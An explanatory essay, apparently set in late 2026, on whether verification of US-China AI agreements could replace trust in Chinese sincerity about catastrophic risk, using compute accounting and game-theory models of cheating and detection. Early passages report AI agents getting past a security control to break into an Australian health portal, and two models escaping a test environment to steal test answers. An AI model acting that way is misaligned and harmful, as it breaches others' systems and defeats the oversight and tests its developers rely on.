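# Whether verifiable AI agreements make Chinese sincerity about catastrophic risk irrelevant

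## The question and the agreements under discussion

The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models, and more than a thousand people who build the American models have asked Washington to help create ways to slow development. Such proposals are driven by fear of catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control, caused either by people misusing AI or by AI acting against its makers' wishes. The two governments have been discussing how to respond since May 2026.

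The United States and China each have reason to suspect that the other would cheat on an AI agreement. Some supporters of an agreement reply that the United States need not trust China because it can check whether China is complying. On this view, it does not matter whether Chinese leaders truly fear AI or merely find it useful to sound worried, so long as the United States would see a violation in time to respond. Others answer that nobody can check AI development that well, so an agreement would depend on trust, and American negotiators must work out what Beijing really wants. The dispute is about verification, which means judging from evidence whether another party is keeping an agreement.

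How much verification an AI agreement needs depends on what the parties promise. A government could sensibly accept a promise to telephone after an accident on evidence that would be far too weak to support a promise to stop building stronger models.

### What an agreement could limit, and why people count chips

The most obvious thing for an agreement to restrict is the training run, the long computation in which a developer produces a new model from data. Governments could cap the size of runs or require a licence above a certain size. They could also restrict automated AI research, in which AI systems design and test their own successors, because each generation might build the next faster than people can follow. Or they could restrict releases, for example by barring companies from selling or publishing a model that helps its users make a pathogen until the model has passed tests. Releases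 are the easiest of these to observe because they happen in public, but a rule about releases would not limit what a laboratory does with a model it keeps to itself.

Most proposals rely on a cruder measure, the computing power ("compute") used to train and run AI. Developers also need data and algorithms, but only compute requires bulky equipment; an algorithm can be sent by email. The specialised chips that supply compute come from a few manufacturers, and developers install them by the thousand in data centres with heavy power lines and cooling equipment.

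Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the chip that serves as the usual unit of computing capacity, manages something like 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. The run would occupy about 29,000 such chips for a hundred days and draw roughly 40 megawatts. That is a lot of hardware to hide, and it is the main reason why anyone thinks AI limits could be checkable at all.

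But counting chips shows only the most a country could do, not what it did, because the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or run automated research. Sales records are also becoming a poorer guide to how many chips China has, because American companies' records don't include chips that China makes and installs at home. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it may buy under licence, as Chinese firms try to build their own, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

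### Warning, pacing and halting

A warning agreement is the least demanding kind. Each government agrees to tell the other when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. This requires named contacts and a shared idea of what counts as serious, but neither government has to stop doing anything. If one government hides an accident, it breaks the agreement and the other may never find out, but that leaves the other roughly where it would have been without an agreement. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar point in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), saying that such a mechanism does not require the two sides to establish strategic trust first.

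A warning between governments requires someone to answer the phone. Lim and Kok recall that when American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The government giving the warning must also know that something has happened, and with AI it may depend on a company to tell it. *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News, describes such a case. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model working on its own through a series of steps, was collecting Australian medical data when a security control blocked it. It then broke into the data portal of a national health institute. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australians on 10 September. A hotline between governments would not have helped in the weeks before OpenAI noticed.

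Pacing is a bigger commitment, though how much bigger depends on the definition. Broadly, both sides would deliberately slow some part of AI development, either now or once it crosses an agreed line. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, called the term vague in an August 2026 report and proposed an "if-then" version. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to carry severe risks, and set thresholds. If developers crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move chips and staff to spreading existing AI through the economy or to research that makes further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster under such a rule than it does today.

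IFP wrote its version for American policymakers. In a treaty with China, inspectors would find it difficult to verify, because a data centre that switches from automated research to serving customers has the same chips and may draw about the same power. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing as well as how many there were.

Under a halt, developers would stop training more capable models altogether, or stop all training runs above a set size. Some researchers, who doubt that developers will learn to control superhuman AI before they build it, have drafted a treaty for a halt. The rule is simpler than pacing, since any large training run would be a violation whatever its purpose. But both sides would have to account for the chips they already own, and being deceived would do far more harm. A country that had stopped could discover that its rival had a covert project, meaning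 AI development hidden from the other parties, and had used the pause to take the lead. A level of doubt that would be tolerable in a warning agreement could therefore make a halt unworkable.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The word "pacing" is now common largely because of an open letter that employees of the leading American AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Shortly before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

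*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, contains 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. A few days later, in a post of August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison put the total at 1,324. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An early tally reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the signers at only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

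The signers asked Washington to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country is in a position to slow down alone. Experts who spoke to Nolan concluded that the labs therefore want an outside body that can verify a slowdown is really happening and hold every company to the same rules. Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the signers, thought that the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

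Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". The letter is vague. IFP found that it gave no specific justification for its main claims and that its request was broad enough to fit many different policies. But the signers, who have an unusually close view of the technology, stated clearly that the world today lacks the tools to pace AI development. So anyone who says "we can check" a pacing agreement is relying on tools that somebody still has to build.

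### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments had discussed AI before, including at a formal meeting in Geneva in 2024. The present round began in May 2026, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing and, by the Chinese account, agreed with President Xi Jinping to hold government talks on AI. Lim and Kok note that nobody formalised the idea at the time. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue now existed. He added that the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

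Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the official Chinese account of the White House talks, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue, should guard together against misuse and must keep the technology under human control. The visit produced a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

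The two governments described even these in different words. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for the technology. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published the same weekend by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence". The difference is trivial, but it illustrates why one side's summary of a deal is weak evidence of what the other side accepted.

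Details of the channel also remained unclear. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using it. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, an American think tank, told Chinese state television that he understood the channel was already running. Yet in mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

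In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue at their next meeting, in Shenzhen. He said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A second report of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), noted that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

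The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had further tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Trump told NBC that both men thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

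On 20 November, Bessent gave a more specific account, reported in AsiaOne. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. An outsider could also hardly check whether either country kept the promise, because the evidence that an officer approved a strike is inside the command system of the military that launched it.

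The Reuters report that AsiaOne carried contains nothing about inspection or verification. It is unclear from the coverage whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue in November. As of early December 2026, the two governments have announced no verified limits on AI. They have a channel for warnings, a plan to compare testing methods, and a pledge about military decisions that each must trust the other to keep. In August, IFP had urged Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

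## What "sincerity" means: belief, interest, intention and reliability

With no inspections in place, Washington has little evidence beyond what Chinese leaders say and do in public, so Americans ask whether those leaders are sincere. Some Americans want to know whether Beijing really believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which is sincere concern in the strict sense. Others are asking about its interest in mutual restraint, meaning whether it would prefer, for whatever reason, that both countries hold back rather than both race. A negotiator may care more about whether China, when it signs, intends to comply. A defence planner may care only about reliability, which is whether China would keep complying later, when it could gain by cheating.

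Belief, interest, intention and reliability do not guarantee one another. A government that fears AI may not want restraint, one that wants restraint may sign an agreement in bad faith, and one that signs in good faith may still break its word.

### Why one does not lead to the next

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of a government that fears superintelligence (AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every mental task) but builds it anyway. The United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. If it holds off, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build one instead. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage, which the United States considers equally bad. The United States therefore builds, because it judges that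 holding off is riskier. It might still welcome a treaty, because an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent would make holding off the less risky choice.

Other frightened governments would not want the treaty at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race partly because the technology is dangerous, since a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and make its systems safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it is unclear how Washington would then bring Beijing under its safety rules without unacceptable consequences. Still, Aschenbrenner's reasoning is sincere, and someone in Beijing could reason the same way about China.

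A government can want both sides to hold back and still plan to cheat. It may prefer mutual restraint to a race, but prefer even more that only its rival holds back. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two AI powers in which mutual restraint leaves both better off, yet each would gain from secretly advancing if nobody were watching.

Even an honest signer can change its mind. In Gan's model, chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch the frozen leader at the start, but less than six after two years. The leader then has less time to react, so deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, even if every party signed it sincerely. States also differ from the players in a simple game because their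 leaders and values change, as the political scientist Robert Jervis noted in his 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Whether a government would gain by cheating depends partly on which game the two governments are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each does best to show restraint if the other does, and to race if the other races. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they cooperate, but can each give up and catch a rabbit alone. Mistrust can prevent cooperation even when nobody wants to cheat. Jervis similarly argued that states may all end up worse off even when all of them would like to keep things as they are.

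The trust dilemma below uses Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, and the prisoner's dilemma changes only one of them, the reward for racing alone. Their printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best in every case, so the order here follows their text.

| What the countries do | Payoff to country A in a trust dilemma | Payoff to country A in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
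| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| A races, B holds back | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 0 |

Country A has an interest in mutual restraint in both games, since 10 is better than 1. But if racing alone is worth 12, A will cheat even when it is certain that B is complying.

In the trust dilemma, A needs only some confidence in B. If p is the probability that B holds back, restraint is the better choice for A when

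10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This is the sort of arithmetic behind Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

The 11 per cent threshold depends heavily on the zero in the bottom row. Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If holding back while the rival races is worth −20 instead of 0, A needs to be about 72 per cent sure of B. The game is still a trust dilemma, but a government would want a good deal of evidence before holding back.

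### How beliefs about AI risk decide the game

*The Manhattan Trap* starts from the assumptions of people who want America to race, which are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a country that races endangers itself in three ways. A nuclear-armed rival that foresees permanent defeat has reason to attack the project before it is finished. Only extremely fast progress could produce so large an advantage, and fast progress leaves engineers the least time to learn how to control the system. Whoever runs a machine that can overpower foreign armies could also use it against their own government.

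A government that accepts all this is in a trust dilemma, because it would not want to build superintelligence if its rival abstained. One that thinks these dangers are exaggerated may instead be in a prisoner's dilemma, even with the same chips and the same rival.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts a number on the crossover. Suppose the rival has stopped. A government that builds anyway has a probability q of losing control, which costs it D, and otherwise wins a prize worth W. Building is tempting only while (1 − q) × W is greater than q × D, so the game changes when

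q = W / (W + D).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government that sees a risk above 10 per cent would rather hold back as long as its rival does. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, any risk above 1 per cent is enough. The harm from losing the race does not appear in the formula, because a country whose rival has stopped cannot lose. It does affect how sure a government must be that its rival has stopped, as seen with the −20.

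Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American think tank RAND, find a similar dividing line. In their model, one of two countries is bound to develop AI that can replace people at most tasks, and each chooses only whether to hurry at the expense of safety. Hurrying is best whatever the other does when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

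where A is now the value of arriving first, B the value of arriving second, x a careful country's chance of beating a hasty one, and c the harm that both suffer if either is hasty. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.2, the left side comes to 2.4. Two governments that put the shared harm at 2 will both hurry, and two that put it at 3 could both be careful.

There may also be a middle range of risk in which beliefs about risk do not determine whether the two sides race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two competing firms and suggested that the results might apply to the United States and China. Only racing was stable at low risk, and only pacing at high risk. In between, both were stable, so the outcome could depend on what each side expected the other to do.

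Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks alike, and they leave differing perceptions to later work. But Americans who doubt Chinese sincerity are worried about just such a difference. Suppose Washington has the trust dilemma payoffs described above and Beijing has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington, if it understands this, will race too. Without verification, the agreement fails if even one government is unworried. In arguing for modest verification, Katzke and Futerman therefore assume that both governments recognise the danger, which is part of what the sceptics doubt.

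### The objection that a lasting lead is worth the risk

Even a government that recognises the risk may decide to take it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that defeat by a stronger rival is an immediate threat, while AI that pursues the wrong goals is a future one. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Under the LessWrong formula, a government that values winning as much as it dreads catastrophe would hold back only if it thought catastrophe was more likely than not.

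In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) applies the objection to monitoring. If neither side expects a small lead to last, both may welcome early warning of what the other is doing. If a large enough lead would become permanent, the country behind may still welcome monitoring, but the leader has no reason to take part.

Katzke and Futerman answer that a prize this large would provoke an attack and make the technology so hard to control. That is a good reply to a leader who thinks victory would be safe because it would be complete, but a weaker one to a government whose engineers report that they have solved the control problem, or which believes it could finish in secret before anyone attacked. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is unlikely because the data centres would be so large. Their argument against racing therefore depends on the data centres being easy to observe, which verification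 also requires.

### Four imagined governments

The differences are easier to see in four invented governments, each of which might say in public that AI must stay under human control.

| Government | Would it sign? | Would it comply? | Would it stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened and honest | Yes | Yes | While it believes its rival is complying |
| Frightened, but trusts only itself to build AI safely | Not while it expects to win | Reluctantly, if it has fallen behind and signed | Until it thinks it can win safely |
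| Unworried, behind and glad to slow the leader | Yes | If it expects inspectors to catch cheating | Until it has caught up |
| Signs in order to cheat | Yes | Only where inspectors look | Until its covert project is ready |

The frightened and honest government is the most desirable partner, but it could still leave the agreement. It is in a trust dilemma, so a credible rumour of a covert American project might persuade it to start its own. In every game that Abraham and colleagues studied, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. Inspections of American data centres would help to keep this government in the agreement.

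The government that trusts only itself may be the most frightened of the four. It fears a careless rival's AI but believes its own would be safe, so it sees a treaty that stops both as delaying the safe one. If it fell behind, it might sign to keep the rival from finishing first. Anyone who judged Beijing's fitness for a treaty by how much it feared AI would rate this kind of government highly, even though it would be a poor partner.

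The unworried government has no sincere concern about catastrophic risk, yet it might keep an agreement for years out of self-interest, because it expects to lose an open race and getting caught cheating could restart one. Without inspections it would probably cheat, and a government with some fear of AI might cheat too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses while the country behind races. Suppose that racing carries a 15 per cent risk, that the winner takes everything, and that losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time on equal terms, the paper's formulas imply that it pauses and its rival races. Both put the same cost on disaster, but the rival has more to gain from cutting corners.

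The government that signs in order to cheat wants the treaty to constrain its rival. It may or may not fear AI. In negotiations it would sound much like the honest government, and it would probably admit inspectors to its declared sites. It differs from the unworried government in how likely it thinks it is to get away with cheating. If it came to expect that inspectors would find its covert project in time, it would have to comply or refuse to sign.

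### What verification could replace

Verification could replace knowledge of a government's intention if it exposed cheating in time. It could also largely replace knowledge of the government's reliability, provided the inspections kept up with the technology. In Gan's model, monitoring that deters cheating in the first year may be too weak to deter it in the second.

A government does not need to be sincerely concerned about catastrophe to want mutual restraint, as the unworried government shows. But concern is one of the main reasons it might want restraint, and a country that expects to win has few others. A country that is behind can want a pause just because it is behind. If the United States is ahead, as Trump says, an agreement may depend more on American fear of catastrophe than on Chinese fear.

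As Daley puts it, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." It can only make an existing interest safer to act on, as in the example of the 10 and 20 per cent risks, where Washington would stop building once it was confident enough that Beijing had stopped. So American negotiators can start by asking whether Beijing would, for any reason, rather have both countries hold back than both race, which is a narrower question than whether it is sincere. If it would, how much more they need to know about its motives depends on how much inspectors can see.

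## The argument that verification can replace trust

If inspectors could see enough, American negotiators might not need to know anything more about Beijing's motives. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reasons this way in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Rivals are usually advised to rebuild trust before they cooperate, and Dong calls that logic "sound" but says "the order is wrong". Dong points out that Cold War rivals agreed to arms control before they trusted each other. Each side used seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections so that it did not have to rely on the other's good intentions. A safety pledge that no outsider can check offers Washington little reassurance, Dong writes, "however sincere it may be". Beijing has a similar problem with safety tests that American institutions design for American companies' closed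 models.

Dong proposes fairly modest checks and does not call for foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. Independent testers would look for dangerous abilities before a model's release, and tamper-evident records would later show which model had run and what it had done. These checks would suit an agreement about releases, but they would not reveal whether a laboratory had secretly trained a stronger model.

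Engineers at Amodo, a firm that builds hardware for checking how people use AI chips, likewise argue in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification could let both countries slow down "without having to naively trust one another". They want a data centre's owner to be able to prove, for example, that its chips are running only existing models, or that a training run uses the agreed code and data, without handing over the model.

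Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, makes a similar case in *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit. She wants governments to develop verification technology "so that we don't have to trust", and to begin before they agree on what to limit. She recalls that physicists once doubted seismometers could tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and that their doubts slowed progress towards a test ban. The monitoring network has since picked up all six North Korean tests. Her fellow guest Tim Fist, of IFP, describes an American X-ray scanner at Soviet missile factories that measured each missile's width without exposing the rest of its design. Neither guest thinks AI verification is that advanced yet. Egan expects that securing the equipment against a determined state would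 take well over a year.

### The four premises

The strongest version of the argument has four premises:

1. Both countries would be better off if both held back than if both raced.
2. Each would probably find a violation by the other in time to respond.
3. A country would lose more from discovery than it could gain by cheating.
4. Both would admit the monitoring that this requires.

If all four are true, a government with no sincere concern about catastrophic risk will still comply, because cheating would leave it worse off. The agreement would hold even if the government's speeches about keeping AI under human control were entirely cynical. Chinese officials could ignore American speeches for the same reason.

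Washington would still have to judge whether Beijing had an interest in mutual restraint. Everything else would depend on what inspectors can find, what consequences a cheater would face and how much access governments will grant, all of which are uncertain for AI. Simple algebra shows how strong each would have to be and how strength in one can offset weakness in another.

### When cheating does not pay

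In game theory, an inspection game is a contest between inspectors and the people they inspect. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) begins with ticket inspectors in Munich. If the fine is 20 times the fare, inspectors can make dodging the fare as expensive, on average, as paying it by checking one passenger in 20, without knowing which passengers are honest.

The first serious work of this kind began in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game theorists to study arms inspections. The subject later spread to other activities where inspection is mandatory, as Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) describe in *Inspection Games*. Officials have often complained that these analysts always assume a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus answers that showing a state does best to comply requires working out what would happen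 if it broke the treaty.

For an AI agreement, let d be the chance of timely detection, which means that the other side finds a violation early enough for its response to remove the benefit. Let G be what a government gains from undetected cheating and L what it loses if the other side catches it, both compared with complying. Cheating then brings a gain of G with probability 1 − d and a loss of L with probability d, so on average it is worth

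(1 − d) × G − d × L.

Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which is true when

d ≥ G / (G + L).

Avenhaus derives the same threshold for arms control treaties, using different notation. If G is 4 and L is 1, inspectors need an 80 per cent chance of catching a violation in time. With L still at 1, they need 50 per cent if G is 1 and 95 per cent if G is 19. These values are illustrative, and only the ratio of G to L matters.

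The third premise, that the loss from discovery exceeds the gain from cheating, is stronger than necessary. When detection is 80 per cent likely, a loss only a quarter as large as the gain is enough. If the loss does exceed the gain, the chance of detection can be below 50 per cent. Tristan Harris, who hosts the podcast, is therefore right to call it a misconception that verification has to be perfect. He says it only has to make evasion so expensive that very few could afford it. That is a reasonable standard for stopping criminals, but in a treaty between two superpowers, both parties could afford to evade verification.

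Even a fairly low chance of detection can deter cheating. In Gan's illustrative model of a pause, a successful secret advance is worth 0.7 more than compliance, and a government loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time and goes back to racing. With those values, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring under Gan's formula.

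Optimists and pessimists can both use this result. An optimist expects Beijing to see that cheating does not pay, and so accepts a 32 per cent chance of detecting a violation. A pessimist worries that Americans have misjudged what Beijing wants, which would leave them with inspections that miss two violations in three. Someone who doubts the estimate of G therefore needs much stricter verification than someone who accepts it.

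### What the chance of detection refers to

A single value of d combines several checks, which might include watching declared data centres, searching for hidden ones and tracing chip shipments. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance at the weakest check, because a government that wants to hide a violation needs to evade only one and will choose the easiest. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in declared data centres but 40 per cent in hidden ones, d is about 0.4. Egan gives the example of Iraq, which ran a secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. International inspectors missed it because they visited only the sites that Iraq had declared.

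The chance of detection also depends on the size of the violation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses devices that would let AI chips prove what they had computed. If testers took apart one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one sabotaged device if 1,000 had been sabotaged. By the same arithmetic, the chance would be 95 per cent if 3,000 had been sabotaged and less than 10 per cent if 100 had. An assessment of AI verification therefore needs to specify how large a violation has to be before it matters.

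### How fear of AI affects the threshold

A government's beliefs about AI risk affect the calculation mainly by changing G, the gain it expects from cheating. If Chinese leaders think that nobody could control the system an agreement forbids, they have little to gain by building it in secret. Sincere concern and verification can therefore substitute for each other, so a government that is more worried about the risk needs less monitoring.

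The formula for the temptation to race alone, from the discussion of trust dilemmas, shows how good a substitute concern is. Say that a successful secret project would be worth 20 to a government, and that losing control would be nine times as bad as success is good, or −180. A government that puts the risk of losing control at q then has

G = 20 × (1 − q) − 180 × q = 20 − 200q.

The table shows how much detection it takes to deter this government if it loses 1 when caught, and if it loses 10.

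| Risk of losing control, as the government sees it | G | Minimum d if L is 1 | Minimum d if L is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 19 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 8% | 4 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 9.5% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10% or more | 0 or less | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty is small, moderate concern makes little difference. Inspectors have to be almost as good to deter a government that sees a 5 per cent risk as one that sees a 0.5 per cent risk. The standard they must meet falls mostly between 8 and 10 per cent, just before the government would stop wanting the system. With a larger penalty, concern starts to help at much lower levels of perceived risk. Weak inspections would therefore be justified only if Beijing were very worried about AI, or if it were somewhat worried and also faced a serious penalty for getting caught.

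Fear can also increase L, because a government that dreads the race has more to lose from discovery if the usual response to a violation is to resume the race. In Gan's model, lower catastrophe risk accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating, and a country whose rival catches it cheating in time loses all of that gain. The illustrative chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

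A government that believes none of this would set all three probabilities to zero. With the rest of Gan's numbers unchanged, its gain from successful cheating would double to 1.4 and its loss from discovery would fall to 0.6. Deterring it would take a 70 per cent chance of timely detection, compared with 32 per cent for a government that accepts the risks. Good inspections would therefore be enough to make both governments comply, but mediocre ones would deter only the government that is worried.

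American officials have relied on similar reasoning before. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* recounts that during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, supporters of relaxed standards assumed that the mere possibility of detection would deter violations and that violating so important a treaty would be irrational. They treated any d above zero as sufficient and took the Soviet G to be close to zero. Someone who says today that China would be mad to cheat on an AI treaty is making the same assumption about G. That assumption may be correct, but it is about what Chinese leaders believe, and verification was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

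### How much trust an agreement still requires

If detection falls short of the threshold, cheating is worthwhile for the partner, and the agreement works only if the partner complies anyway. It might do so because it takes its promises seriously or overestimates the inspectors. How likely compliance must be for the other side to accept the agreement depends on what that side stands to gain and lose.

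Take the United States as the side deciding whether to sign. Let V be its benefit if China complies, H the harm it suffers if China cheats undetected, and C its cost if it detects Chinese cheating in time. If China cheats, the average cost to the United States is

K = (1 − d) × H + d × C.

Let t be the probability that China complies even though cheating would pay. Signing is worthwhile if t × V is at least (1 − t) × K, which means

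t ≥ K / (V + K).

For illustration, suppose V is 1, H is 5 and C is 0.5, so being deceived is five times as bad as a working agreement is good. The table keeps the earlier incentives, with G at 4 and L at 1.

| Chance of timely detection (d) | Average cost if China cheats (K) | Minimum trust (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 1.85 | 0.65 |
| 0.79 | 1.45 | 0.59 |
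| 0.8 or more | No reason to cheat | None |

When the chance of detecting cheating is below 80 per cent, verification only limits the damage from cheating, and the United States still has to think China more likely than not to comply. At 80 per cent, verification removes China's reason to cheat, so the United States no longer needs to trust it. Raising the chance of detection from zero to 79 per cent lowers the required confidence in Chinese compliance from 83 to 59 per cent, and one more percentage point of detection removes the requirement.

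No real agreement would have such a cliff, which appears because the calculation treats G and L as known. Washington does not know how tempting cheating looks to Beijing. That depends partly on how dangerous Chinese leaders think the technology is, so the sincerity of their concern still matters for estimating G. Washington could avoid having to judge their sincerity by building inspections good enough to deter the most tempted government it can imagine. A 95 per cent chance of detection would deter any government whose gain from cheating was no more than 19 times its loss from getting caught.

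Evidence about Chinese beliefs is still valuable when inspections are weaker. Suppose American analysts see a 60 per cent chance that Beijing's G is 1, a 25 per cent chance that it is 4 and a 15 per cent chance that it is 19, with L at 1 in every case. A detection probability of 0.7 would deter Beijing only if its G was 1, so the chance of compliance would be 60 per cent, just below the 65 per cent that Washington requires. If engineers raised the detection probability to 0.8, Beijing would also comply if its G was 4. The chance of compliance would then be 85 per cent, and Washington would require only 58 per cent.

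Better intelligence could achieve the same result. If new evidence convinced the analysts there was a 70 per cent chance that Beijing's G was only 1, Washington could sign with detection still at 0.7. The evidence would have to be about what Chinese leaders privately believe, rather than what they say in public.

The Cold War literature on verification contains a more formal version of this problem. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, supposes that the other government is one of three types. A complier keeps the treaty regardless of inspections, a violator breaks it regardless, and a deterrable government complies only if inspections are good enough. Verification therefore changes only the deterrable government's behaviour. If the partner is almost certainly a violator, having no treaty is better.

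If the partner is almost certainly a complier, inspections can do more harm than good by producing false accusations. Suppose that inspectors wrongly accuse one honest partner in ten, and that a false accusation wipes out half the treaty's value for the accuser. With violators ruled out, inspecting is worthwhile under Weissenberger's formula whenever there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the partner is deterrable. Inspections are therefore worth having unless the two governments trust each other almost completely. Weissenberger was writing as American fears of the Soviet Union faded, when some officials had begun to question the need for strict verification.

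*Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the theory of inspections, states that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. That is mildly encouraging, although most inspected parties are not deciding whether to give up a chance of military dominance.

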